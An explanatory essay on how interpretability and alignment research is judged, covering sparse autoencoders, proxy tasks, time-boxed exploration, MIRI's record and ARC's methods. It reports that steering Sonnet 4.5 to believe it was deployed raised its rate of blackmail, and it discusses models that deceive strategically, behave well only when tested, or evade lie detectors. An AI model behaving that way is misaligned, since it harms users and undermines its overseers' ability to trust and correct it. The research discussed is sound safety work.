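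### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

SAEs show what difference it makes to switch from internal metrics to outside tasks. An SAE takes the model's internal activity at some point, a list of numbers *x*, and converts it into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. In its standard form, training minimises

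‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*z*),

where *S*(*z*) penalises the use of many features and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The two terms pull against each other, because more active features allow a closer approximation. Researchers therefore compared designs by how well they reconstructed the activity at a given level of sparsity, often by putting *x̂* in place of *x* and measuring how much worse the language model then predicted text.

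The DeepMind team found designs that did better on this comparison but had trouble saying what the improvement meant. The team had hoped that SAEs would provide an interpretable version of any internal activity, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper on the technique, it still knew little about whether that was realistic. Nobody expected to reach the ideal of zero error, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful for anything.

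The team learned more from predictions about outside tasks. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. The team expected a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, because its parts would be interpretable, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. As a partial exception, the team notes that another group's SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, though they did worse than the alternatives on English-only data.

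*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with many other methods on detecting passages that contain a concept and on steering a model to work the concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma models. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them meant a zero overall.

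| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the benchmark team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

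Difference in means computes a steering vector in the usual way, but from averages over many examples instead of a single pair of prompts. This simple method outperformed SAEs on both tasks, and prompting outperformed every other method tested at steering.

The SAEs did poorly at detection partly because of how their features were labelled. The labels were generated automatically, and Wu and colleagues say such labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 by exploiting regularities in the machine-written passages. The SAEs' low score with their original labels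 is more informative, since even word counts did much better.

The ranking of methods on one task also doesn't determine their ranking on another. Steering vectors did far worse than prompting in this comparison, yet a steering vector worked on Sonnet 4.5. It is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge in a prompt, but a prompt may not convince a suspicious model that a test is real.

SAEs did help when researchers didn't yet know what to look for. The features for known and unknown entities and the hidden goal are examples, and Google DeepMind also credits a closely related tool with showing that models plan ahead. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic's researchers used SAEs to compare an early version of the model with the final one, and found that features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity on the misalignment tests had grown most. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious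 content" feature in longer simulated conversations increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, and it was one of two directions that Anthropic singled out for this effect. According to Google DeepMind, though, the best steering vector in the audit came from a single pair of prompts, despite the field's effort on SAEs. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. It made SAEs a lower priority, a decision it doubts it could have reached with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

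By 2026 the debate had shifted to how researchers should choose and label features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA's steering performance on AxBench if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This recovers much of what SAEs seemed to lack, but it requires supervision, which SAEs were meant to avoid. LoRA was also well behind prompting in the original comparison. The paper also presents evidence that high sparsity may not be necessary for good steering, which casts further doubt on the value of optimizing sparsity, one of the two quantities SAE designers had long tried to improve.

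### Gao's case for ambitious interpretability

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao gives two reasons for still trying to understand networks completely. The first is that several explanations often fit the same outward behaviour, for instance when the question is whether a model is scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging with print statements, where each message reveals only a little and together they may mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's inner state, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

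Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. He compares using a method without that understanding to changing settings in faulty software until it happens to run. He says many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and their users are just hoping they last long enough.

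Gao's claim that this work has good feedback rests on two measures of progress. The first is feature quality. To measure it, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation to simulate the feature's activity, and replace the real values in the model with the simulated ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. The second is circuit faithfulness, meaning whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The strict test is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activity inside the model with activity from other inputs where their explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

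Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these metrics that researchers can devise. Gao sees this as a sign that the metrics leave methods plenty of room to improve. But a zero for every method doesn't show which one is closest to working, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. Gao also sees a problem with incentives, because a result that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test. He proposes that the field value rigour more highly.

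His main evidence of progress is a new way of training models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

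The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close some text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

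The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later part of the model finds the mark and copies its type to the place where the quotation has to close. In 2022, researchers described a well-known circuit for a behaviour that Gao considers roughly as complex. That circuit involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels.

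Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The researchers found that the model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. This implies that in a very long list, the average should fall and the model should leave out the outer closing bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation also implied that a stray bracket in an earlier comment could make the model close a simple list with two brackets, which it did.

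These predictions meet Google DeepMind's standard for pragmatic work. Its essay lists fooling a model with hand-made examples as one good test of understanding, and anyone can see whether a model has closed a list correctly without knowing what a circuit is. Ambitious research passed an outside test here, although the behaviour was trivial.

Gao and colleagues say that their method can't fully explain the most advanced models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For interpretation by hand, they chose three circuits that looked simple, and each still took about a day. Their test, which freezes activity at its average, is also weaker than causal scrubbing. Rather than explain the most advanced models fully, they hope to build interpretable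 models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger ones, or to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one. In an early trial of the second idea, they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model, translated the change into a linked ordinary model, and made that model much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark.

Gao conceded in 2025 that randomly chosen parts of a sparse model were far harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights across such models can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models.

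A commenter under Gao's essay doubts that complete understanding is possible, because anyone who answers a question about a model would also have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it invalidates the answer. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to establish what any part does. The commenter asks why the aim should be called ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers. He still wants the work to continue, partly because he thinks much of it is more likely to apply to very different future systems.

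### When the score replaces the goal

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh argued that proxy tasks displace understanding as a goal. He imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a chosen measure, and expects the second to dominate because its results are easier to see. Interpretability researchers have the extra burden of working with a model's internals, yet must compete with simpler methods that avoid it. Projects survive if they beat those methods, regardless of how much they add to understanding. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit to either understanding the model or improving the measure.

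Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. The method trains Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can't tell which part of the activity led to a given explanation, and that the text might describe something that isn't there. Yogesh concludes that the method doesn't provide understanding and may also fail as a safety monitor, since it could wrongly report that a model was thinking about being in a test.

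The essay is a personal blog post that argues from this one example and doesn't show that good research has lost out. It also treats the two scoreboards as more separate than they need to be. The hidden-goal audit scored researchers on what they found out about a model, and the bracket predictions tested an explanation. For projects whose contribution is understanding, Google DeepMind asks mainly for predictions that could fail and puts less weight on beating other methods. Yogesh's worry is more convincing when applied to which projects continue. A team that drops every technique that loses to prompting will also drop some that were slowly helping researchers understand how models work, and its scores won't show that loss.

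Google DeepMind warns that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could do extremely well on a benchmark full of open admissions but miss any model that deceives people strategically.

A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a method's score is the sum of its real merit and the effect of a quirk that helps it only on this benchmark, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If researchers try 100 methods and keep the one with the highest score, on average only half of its lead over a typical method is real. More examples from the same benchmark won't reveal the error, because the quirk will help on those too. If the researchers keep adjusting the winner to raise its score, they may increase the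 quirk's effect and not the method's merit.

The team therefore recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own results. They should ask how they could improve on the task without getting closer to the North Star, and what they would miss by looking only at the score. They should also test the method on a different kind of data. For the lie detector, that could mean trying it on a model that deceives without ever admitting it in writing. If progress on the task no longer reflects progress toward the North Star, they should change the task or find another.

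## Open-ended exploration and time limits

Some research starts without a proxy task because the researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. They may have noticed something odd in a model's behaviour, or may just be curious about how it works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks such curiosity can lead to important insights, but warns that an intellectually satisfying idea may be neither true nor useful. It therefore recommends time-boxing, in which researchers decide in advance how long to explore and, when that time is up, whether to continue.

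### How the DeepMind team limits exploration

The team first recommends limiting exploration to "robustly useful" settings, which look worthwhile from several points of view and not just under one theory of change. Examples are the long written reasoning of recent models, deception in models that people already use, and whether models have anything like goals or beliefs. Settings that few people have studied are better still. The team leaves out very small language models and model organisms, because someone who explores them freely can easily end up studying quirks that advanced models don't share. A commenter who prefers model organisms for testing methods agreed on this point.

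Within the time box, researchers follow their curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks. Every few days they should still ask what the main idea is and whether they have got lost. The team aims for a two-week time box, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that slow or expensive experiments need longer. When the time is up, the researchers look for an objective task that would confirm their insight, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one but want to go on, they set a second time box, but the team advises against a third. Anyone who goes through several rounds without confirming anything interesting should consider switching to a focused project, which will build skills for later exploration.

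In reply to objections, the team describes a milder rule. Researchers can treat the limit as a reminder to "check in after two weeks" and carry on if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they do so deliberately. The limit also applies to an approach rather than a problem, so someone could work on one hard problem for years in a series of two-week attempts.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, which the team supervised, shows how a task can come after exploration. They compared a reasoning model, trained to write out long chains of thought, with the base model it was made from. At each word, they measured how much the two models' predictions of the next word differed. The predictions were mostly similar but diverged sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step.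 When the researchers gave the base model the word "Wait" and let it continue, it backtracked fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times.

To test this, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have set this task at the start of the project, because it tests a discovery that had not yet been made. The team calls its account stylised, so it is a better guide to their method than to how much time they spent on dead ends.

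The team often recommends a compromise for less experienced researchers: adopt a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider. It did this with a large collection of transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. One tentative task was to find strange behaviour, and another was to find evaluation awareness. The team found both, including a model that wrote "My trust in reality is fading" as an example of strange behaviour. The team says its work on the transcripts was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

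### Longer exploration at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic explores with fewer restrictions, according to Google DeepMind, which discussed the approach with him. The team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever tools it has until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

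The work on steering Sonnet 4.5 began as open-ended exploration, when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model toward believing that it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more often, and the researchers saw immediately that this result was worth pursuing.

Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot normally plays. The researchers tried many things for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which the model's internal activity varied most seemed to represent this character. That discovery led them to an objective task, which was to keep activity high along that direction and test whether the model became harder to jailbreak without losing ability. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked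 for proxy tasks from the beginning. The team's own limit of two weeks and one extension could have ended the project before the discovery, if the extension were also two weeks.

The DeepMind team thinks two conditions justify Lindsey's approach. His researchers are often among the first to examine a new model's internals, and they have private data such as training transcripts, so there is likely to be something interesting to find. They also have unusually good taste in which leads to follow. The team expects that many of its readers meet neither condition.

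These explanations are plausible, but they are based on looking back at successes. Without knowing how many of each team's explorations found nothing, nobody can say which set of rules produces more discoveries per month of work.

### When a time box saves time

In his talk on the team's new approach, Nanda says that most research directions are not fruitful and that researchers need something to help them "fail fast". To see when a time box does this, suppose that 10% of directions are good, and that a full attempt takes 26 weeks and succeeds whenever the direction is good. A researcher who fully attempts every direction needs an average of ten attempts, or 260 weeks, per success.

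Now suppose the researcher treats the first two weeks of each attempt as a trial and continues for the other 24 only if the direction shows promise. By then a share *s* of good directions show promise, as do 10% of bad ones. The average direction takes 2 + 24(0.1*s* + 0.09) weeks and produces 0.1*s* successes, so the expected number of weeks per success is

[2 + 24(0.1*s* + 0.09)] / 0.1*s* = 24 + 41.6/*s*.

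| Good directions that show promise within two weeks | Weeks per success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 66 |
| 60% | 93 |
| 30% | 163 |
| About 18% | 260, the same as without trials |
| 10% | 440 |

At *s* = 0.6, the researcher abandons 40% of all good directions but still needs only about a third as much time per success. Giving up a good idea does little harm if another will come along. At *s* = 0.1, good and bad directions look the same after two weeks, so the trial eliminates nine in ten at random, and the researcher learns nothing from the two weeks spent on each of them.

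The dispute is therefore about whether good ideas look different from bad ones early on. Google DeepMind's team says that working out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them. That is a reason to check on projects, but it also suggests that a check after two weeks may often be wrong. The team believes from experience that many researchers persist too long, but it does not estimate anything like *s*.

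The model also partly supports the limit on extensions. If *s* is 0.6, a direction that fails its trial has less than a 5% chance of being good, compared with 10% for a new one. So two more weeks would be better spent on a new direction, unless the researcher has seen something encouraging that the pass-or-fail result leaves out.

A longer trial can be better when ideas take time to mature. Suppose only 10% of good directions show promise after two weeks but 60% do after eight, while the rate for bad ones stays at 10%. An eight-week trial then reduces the time per success to about 178 weeks. This would favour trials of roughly the month or two that Lu's project took. Trials also save less time when more directions are good. If half of all directions were good, full attempts would take 52 weeks per success, and two-week trials with *s* = 0.6 would reduce that only to about 35. Lindsey's access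 to new models could give him a larger share of good directions, which fits the DeepMind team's view that he has less need to fail fast.

The model assumes an endless supply of directions, but a field may have only a few serious ideas for solving a problem, in which case abandoning 40% of the good ones could mean never solving it. It also assumes that a researcher learns nothing from one attempt that would help with the next, though months on a failed project may teach them enough to recognise a better one.

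The most important thing the model leaves out is that some successes are worth more than others. Suppose nine directions in 100 lead to ordinary successes and one leads to a breakthrough. Suppose also that ordinary good directions show promise within two weeks 60% of the time, but future breakthroughs do so only 10% of the time, no more often than bad ideas. Two-week trials then produce less value per week than full attempts if a breakthrough is worth more than about 32 ordinary successes. But if more than about 21% of future breakthroughs showed promise within two weeks, trials would produce more value per week however valuable breakthroughs were.

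Google DeepMind's team concedes that rare, very large successes may account for more of the total value of basic science than of other research, and that strict time limits may sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much to prioritize undirected research, but they agree that ideally some of the field should do it. Even so, the team thinks curiosity-driven work is already more common than its value warrants, mainly because so many researchers enjoy it.

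### Searching without an objective

If the path to a goal first leads away from it, a trial that tests for progress will reject the right directions and keep the wrong ones, which is worse than missing good ideas at random. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), a paper on evolutionary search, in which a computer repeatedly varies a set of candidate designs and selects some to produce the next generation.

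Their candidates were small neural networks that steered simulated robots through mazes. In the ordinary version of the search, a network scored better the closer its robot finished to the goal. In the other version, called novelty search, the goal played no part in the score. The researchers rewarded a network for finishing somewhere new, using the measure

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*),

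where *x* is the point at which the robot stopped and *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the *k* nearest stopping points of other robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. A robot that stopped where many others had stopped scored badly, and one that reached an empty corner scored well. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version that selected networks at random. They tried each version 40 times on two mazes.

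| Basis of selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The hard maze has dead ends that are close to the goal in a straight line, while the real route first leads away from it. Rewarding closeness therefore filled the population with robots stuck in dead ends, and did no better than random selection. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. Novelty search avoided this problem because a dead end stopped being new once a few robots had been there. Even on the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed fewer evaluations, averaging about 18,000 against about 56,000 for ordinary search.

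In a later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to science and invention. They accept that objectives work well for modest goals, when people can already see how to get there. But they argue that the stepping stones to very ambitious goals usually don't resemble those goals. Vacuum tubes were essential to early electronic computers, for example, but the people who developed them weren't trying to build computers. Stanley and Lehman advise collecting stepping stones because they are interesting, without asking whether they bring a particular goal closer.

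Dmitry Vaintrob recommends something similar for alignment. He thinks researchers should try to understand more about AI, so that they can build better models of it later, without first having to plan how each piece of work will save the world. For example, he thinks they shouldn't need such a plan to measure creativity in image-generating models.

The maze results show that following an objective can be no better than chance, and much worse than ignoring the objective. They don't show how often this happens in research, since Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive. Novelty search also relied on quick trials. It needed about 35,000 evaluations on average to solve the hard maze, which would take a person about 1,350 years if each trial lasted two weeks and they ran one at a time. Novelty was easy to measure in the maze because a robot's stopping point is just a pair of coordinates,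 but researchers have no simple measure of how new an idea is. A computer can also tell immediately when a robot has reached the goal, whereas someone who came across an important stepping stone toward safe AI might not recognise it.

Another of Lehman and Stanley's experiments gives some support to the DeepMind team's advice on where to explore. When they opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search lost its advantage, because robots could keep finding new places by wandering into the empty space outside. A robustly useful setting acts somewhat like the wall, since it keeps a curious researcher among questions that are likely to matter. The time box also differs from the objective that failed in the maze, because nobody ranks ideas by their closeness to safe AGI during the two weeks, and at the end a researcher can choose any task that tests the insight. But novelty search archives every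 sufficiently new result, while a researcher whose time box ends without a task is supposed to move on.

### Breakthroughs and incremental progress

At a workshop in December 2025, organisers asked David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, for his opinion of the DeepMind team's essay. His reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), tells the story of Galileo. Venetian glassmakers had long made spectacles, which Bau treats as the pragmatic science of the day. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own and soon improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. When he showed Venice's senators ships too far away to see with the naked eye, they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons circling Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people can take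 apart a thinking system other than a brain and study what thinking is.

A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the passage. Galileo first noticed Jupiter's moons in January 1610, realised within days that they were circling the planet, and published in March. A two-week limit would hardly have hindered him, but having to explain the practical benefit beforehand might have.

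Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's essay, objects mainly to that kind of demand. He is sceptical of choosing research by its theory of change, its expected impact or whether it will pay off within ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he calls a provocative version of the claim, he asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, while considering only plans that would work within ten years.

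This is a stronger argument against requiring a theory of change than against requiring a test. Newton could not have foreseen all the uses of mechanics, but he could check whether it explained the motion of the planets. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It says theories of change and North Stars probably matter less to someone who simply wants to understand neural networks, but that such a person should still validate insights with objective tasks.

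Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, responded to Ngo's complaint that much of AI safety had become "marginalist" and was no longer even trying to solve alignment. Shah isn't a neutral party, since the essay thanks him for having been right about many of its points well before its authors were. He argued that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginalist work, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. He added that many people do believe such work can greatly reduce the risk.

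Ngo then said that "marginalist" was a poor word because it combined two kinds of work he doubts. Some people have stopped trying to make models more aligned and instead produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Others still try, but take an engineering approach, and he puts nearly all of Shah's examples in that group, including chain-of-thought monitoring. He wants more scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Shah stood by his claim about progress with "engineering" in place of "marginalist", but pointed out that engineering in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science.

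Ngo's claim about breakthroughs and Shah's about ordinary progress could both be true. Most advances may be incremental even if a few breakthroughs make many of them possible, and neither man counts how many there are of each. Newton and Darwin are poor evidence of how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because the curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. Studies of what happens when funders give scientists more time and freedom are better evidence.

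Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether engineering work helps at all. Ngo considers interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents) almost the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. He can't tell whether most of the rest is helpful, harmful or neither, and thinks engineering reduces risk only if people get lucky. Shah agrees that any one project could backfire but expects the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. He argues that when success is neither almost certain nor almost hopeless, many different improvements should each raise the odds. If Shah is right, a two-week limit that mostly produces modest improvements is still useful, but if Ngo is right, producing them at a higher rate may do little to reduce risk.

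They also disagree about what settings produce good research. In a separate post, Ngo writes that the most productive intellectual environments strongly encourage unusual thinking, and cites the early years of the online forum LessWrong and of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In an older exchange about hiring, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, one participant would rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by neural networks who thinks little about alignment than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull. Another would hire the person who cares about AI going well, and thinks Sam Marks gets more done than most of the field because he aims to make interpretability techniques useful.

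Another commenter under the essay was uneasy about curiosity because it had driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. He would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow it, since some safety problems are hard to see and people who ignore strategy can make matters worse. Ngo replied that the early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning paused that effort in favour of more legible metrics. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to a theory afterwards, and proposed a way to check. If he is right, a significant reason researchers avoided deep learning in its early days should have been that it gave little insight into cognition. He suspected this was true but had not looked it up.

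## Long-term theoretical work and how it is checked

Agent foundations, which Ngo favours, offers little to experiment on. Its researchers try to define precisely what it means for a system to reason, pursue goals or trust its successors, and they hope the answers will hold for systems far more capable than today's. Such work can take decades, so they need a way to find out sooner if they are wrong.

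Mathematics gives theoretical work its quickest check. A proof either works or has a gap, and a single counterexample disproves a general claim. This feedback has little delay and almost no noise. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so its relevance depends on whether those assumptions describe the AI that people will build.

No proof can show that a definition captures an informal idea, but agreement between independent attempts to define it can be evidence that it does. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published a definition of what can be computed. The definitions looked very different but covered exactly the same functions, which helped persuade mathematicians that both were right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the theorists share the same background. Testing a theory's predictions against real systems is the most relevant check, but for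 a theory of very capable AI it may be the last to become available.

### MIRI's research record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the longest record of this kind of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013, according to the institute's strategy update (MIRI, 2024).

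One of the problems was how to reason about mathematics under uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the probability that the trillionth digit of π is a 7 must be 0 or 1, even for someone who has never calculated it.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, offers a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. They imagine a market in shares tied to these statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability. Each day a theorem prover publishes more proofs, and traders buy and sell using only strategies that a computer can carry out fairly efficiently. The prices count as good reasoning if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and his colleagues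 proved that an algorithm can set such prices.

This condition has many consequences. If the traders can find no pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" has to settle near 10% long before anyone computes the digit. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly betting against the price. Over time the prices also come to obey the laws of probability. Researchers had wanted many of these properties separately, so the fact that one condition implies them is some evidence that it is the right condition. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the proofs don't establish how soon its prices become reliable. The paper answered a question about ideal reasoning, and whether the answer helps anyone make an AI safe is still an open question.

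In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In a 2018 update, Soares described their aim as "deconfusion", which roughly means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. Deconfusion is hard to state as a milestone, and the privacy policy meant that outsiders could not check whether MIRI was making progress towards it.

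In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This verdict did not cover agent foundations, which continued on a small scale. It reflected the two leaders' expectations, and Soares did not point to a theorem that turned out false or an experiment that went the wrong way.

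The 2024 update, which explains why MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities, places more emphasis on how little time might remain. MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and its researchers' median estimate in a late 2023 poll was nine years until AGI. The public and policymakers had also reacted better than expected to warnings about AI. By the end of 2024, according to its end-of-year update, MIRI expected a catastrophe unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

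MIRI's statements mix two different claims, that the approach failed and that time ran out. The 2020 verdict is closer to the first. The 2024 update mostly makes the second, though it adds that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed, and that most researchers were working on topics peripheral to the main difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a third view, that people should not attempt technical alignment until they have found ways to enhance their cognitive ability. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI colleague, disagreed with the new priorities because she thought research was still the institute's greater advantage beyond the short term.

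A commenter under the update considers MIRI too pessimistic and estimates that only 10 to 20 people have tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a belief in absolute rest, and then Einstein published special relativity. If conceptual progress comes that suddenly, a field can look stuck until shortly before it succeeds.

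Years without a breakthrough are only weak evidence that a theoretical research programme is hopeless. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be hopeless or to have a 5% chance of a breakthrough each year. After ten years without one, the chance that it is viable has fallen only from 50% to 37%. But the chance of a breakthrough in the next nine years is then about 14%, so someone could reasonably stop relying on the programme without believing that anything had refuted it. A lack of intermediate results as well would be stronger evidence against the programme, because a viable one should produce some along the way.

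### Counterexamples at ARC

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, began with a method meant to find flaws in ideas quickly. A builder proposes a training algorithm, and a breaker describes a plausible case in which it produces a dangerous AI. The builder then revises the proposal or gives it up. A round can take only hours or days because nobody has to train a model.

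ARC's first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), works through many rounds of proposals by a builder and counterexamples by a breaker. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. The builder wants a second program, a reporter, that reveals whether the AI knows the diamond is safe, and proposes training it on cases in which people can tell the right answer. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. This would work as well as honesty on the training cases, but if a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the reporter would report that the diamond was safe. The builder might then favour simpler reporters, and the breaker would describe a case in which imitating the person is simpler than telling the truth.

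A defeat of this kind doesn't show that the algorithm would fail in practice. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves every instance of the travelling salesman problem, yet people routinely solve large instances. ARC uses this strict standard because developers won't get to choose which case they face. However, as with Gao's strictest metrics, every proposal can fail the standard equally.

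### A measurable target

ARC later adopted a target that allows for partial success. *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for judging its progress or deciding when a method was good enough. ARC now asks whether a method can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

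The question matters for safety because random testing is bad at finding rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent events happen, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew from the model's internals that a catastrophe required all three events, and that they were independent, could estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

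To state the target exactly, suppose that a network *M* receives a context *c* and a random input *x*. Let *μ*(*c*) and *σ*²(*c*) be the mean and variance of its output in that context. Averaging 1/*ε*² random runs gives an expected squared error of *ε*²*σ*²(*c*). ARC conjectures that for any type of network there is an estimator *G* that takes no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor, and satisfies

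E[(*G*(*c*) − *μ*(*c*))²] ≤ *ε*² E[*σ*²(*c*)],

where both averages are over random contexts. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimator may use an explanation of the network, provided that the explanation is not much longer than the network's own list of weights. The contexts are there to prevent cheating. In an earlier version with only one average to estimate, the "explanation" could simply have stated the answer.

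The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimates may never rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, a sampler would estimate an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator with an initial estimate of 0, and no structural reason to revise it, would account for only those 100 inputs and keep its estimate for the rest at 0. This rule is meant to stop a deceptive model from passing by behaving well whenever it is tested. ARC's researchers judge for themselves what satisfies the rule, so this part of the check is less objective than the inequality.

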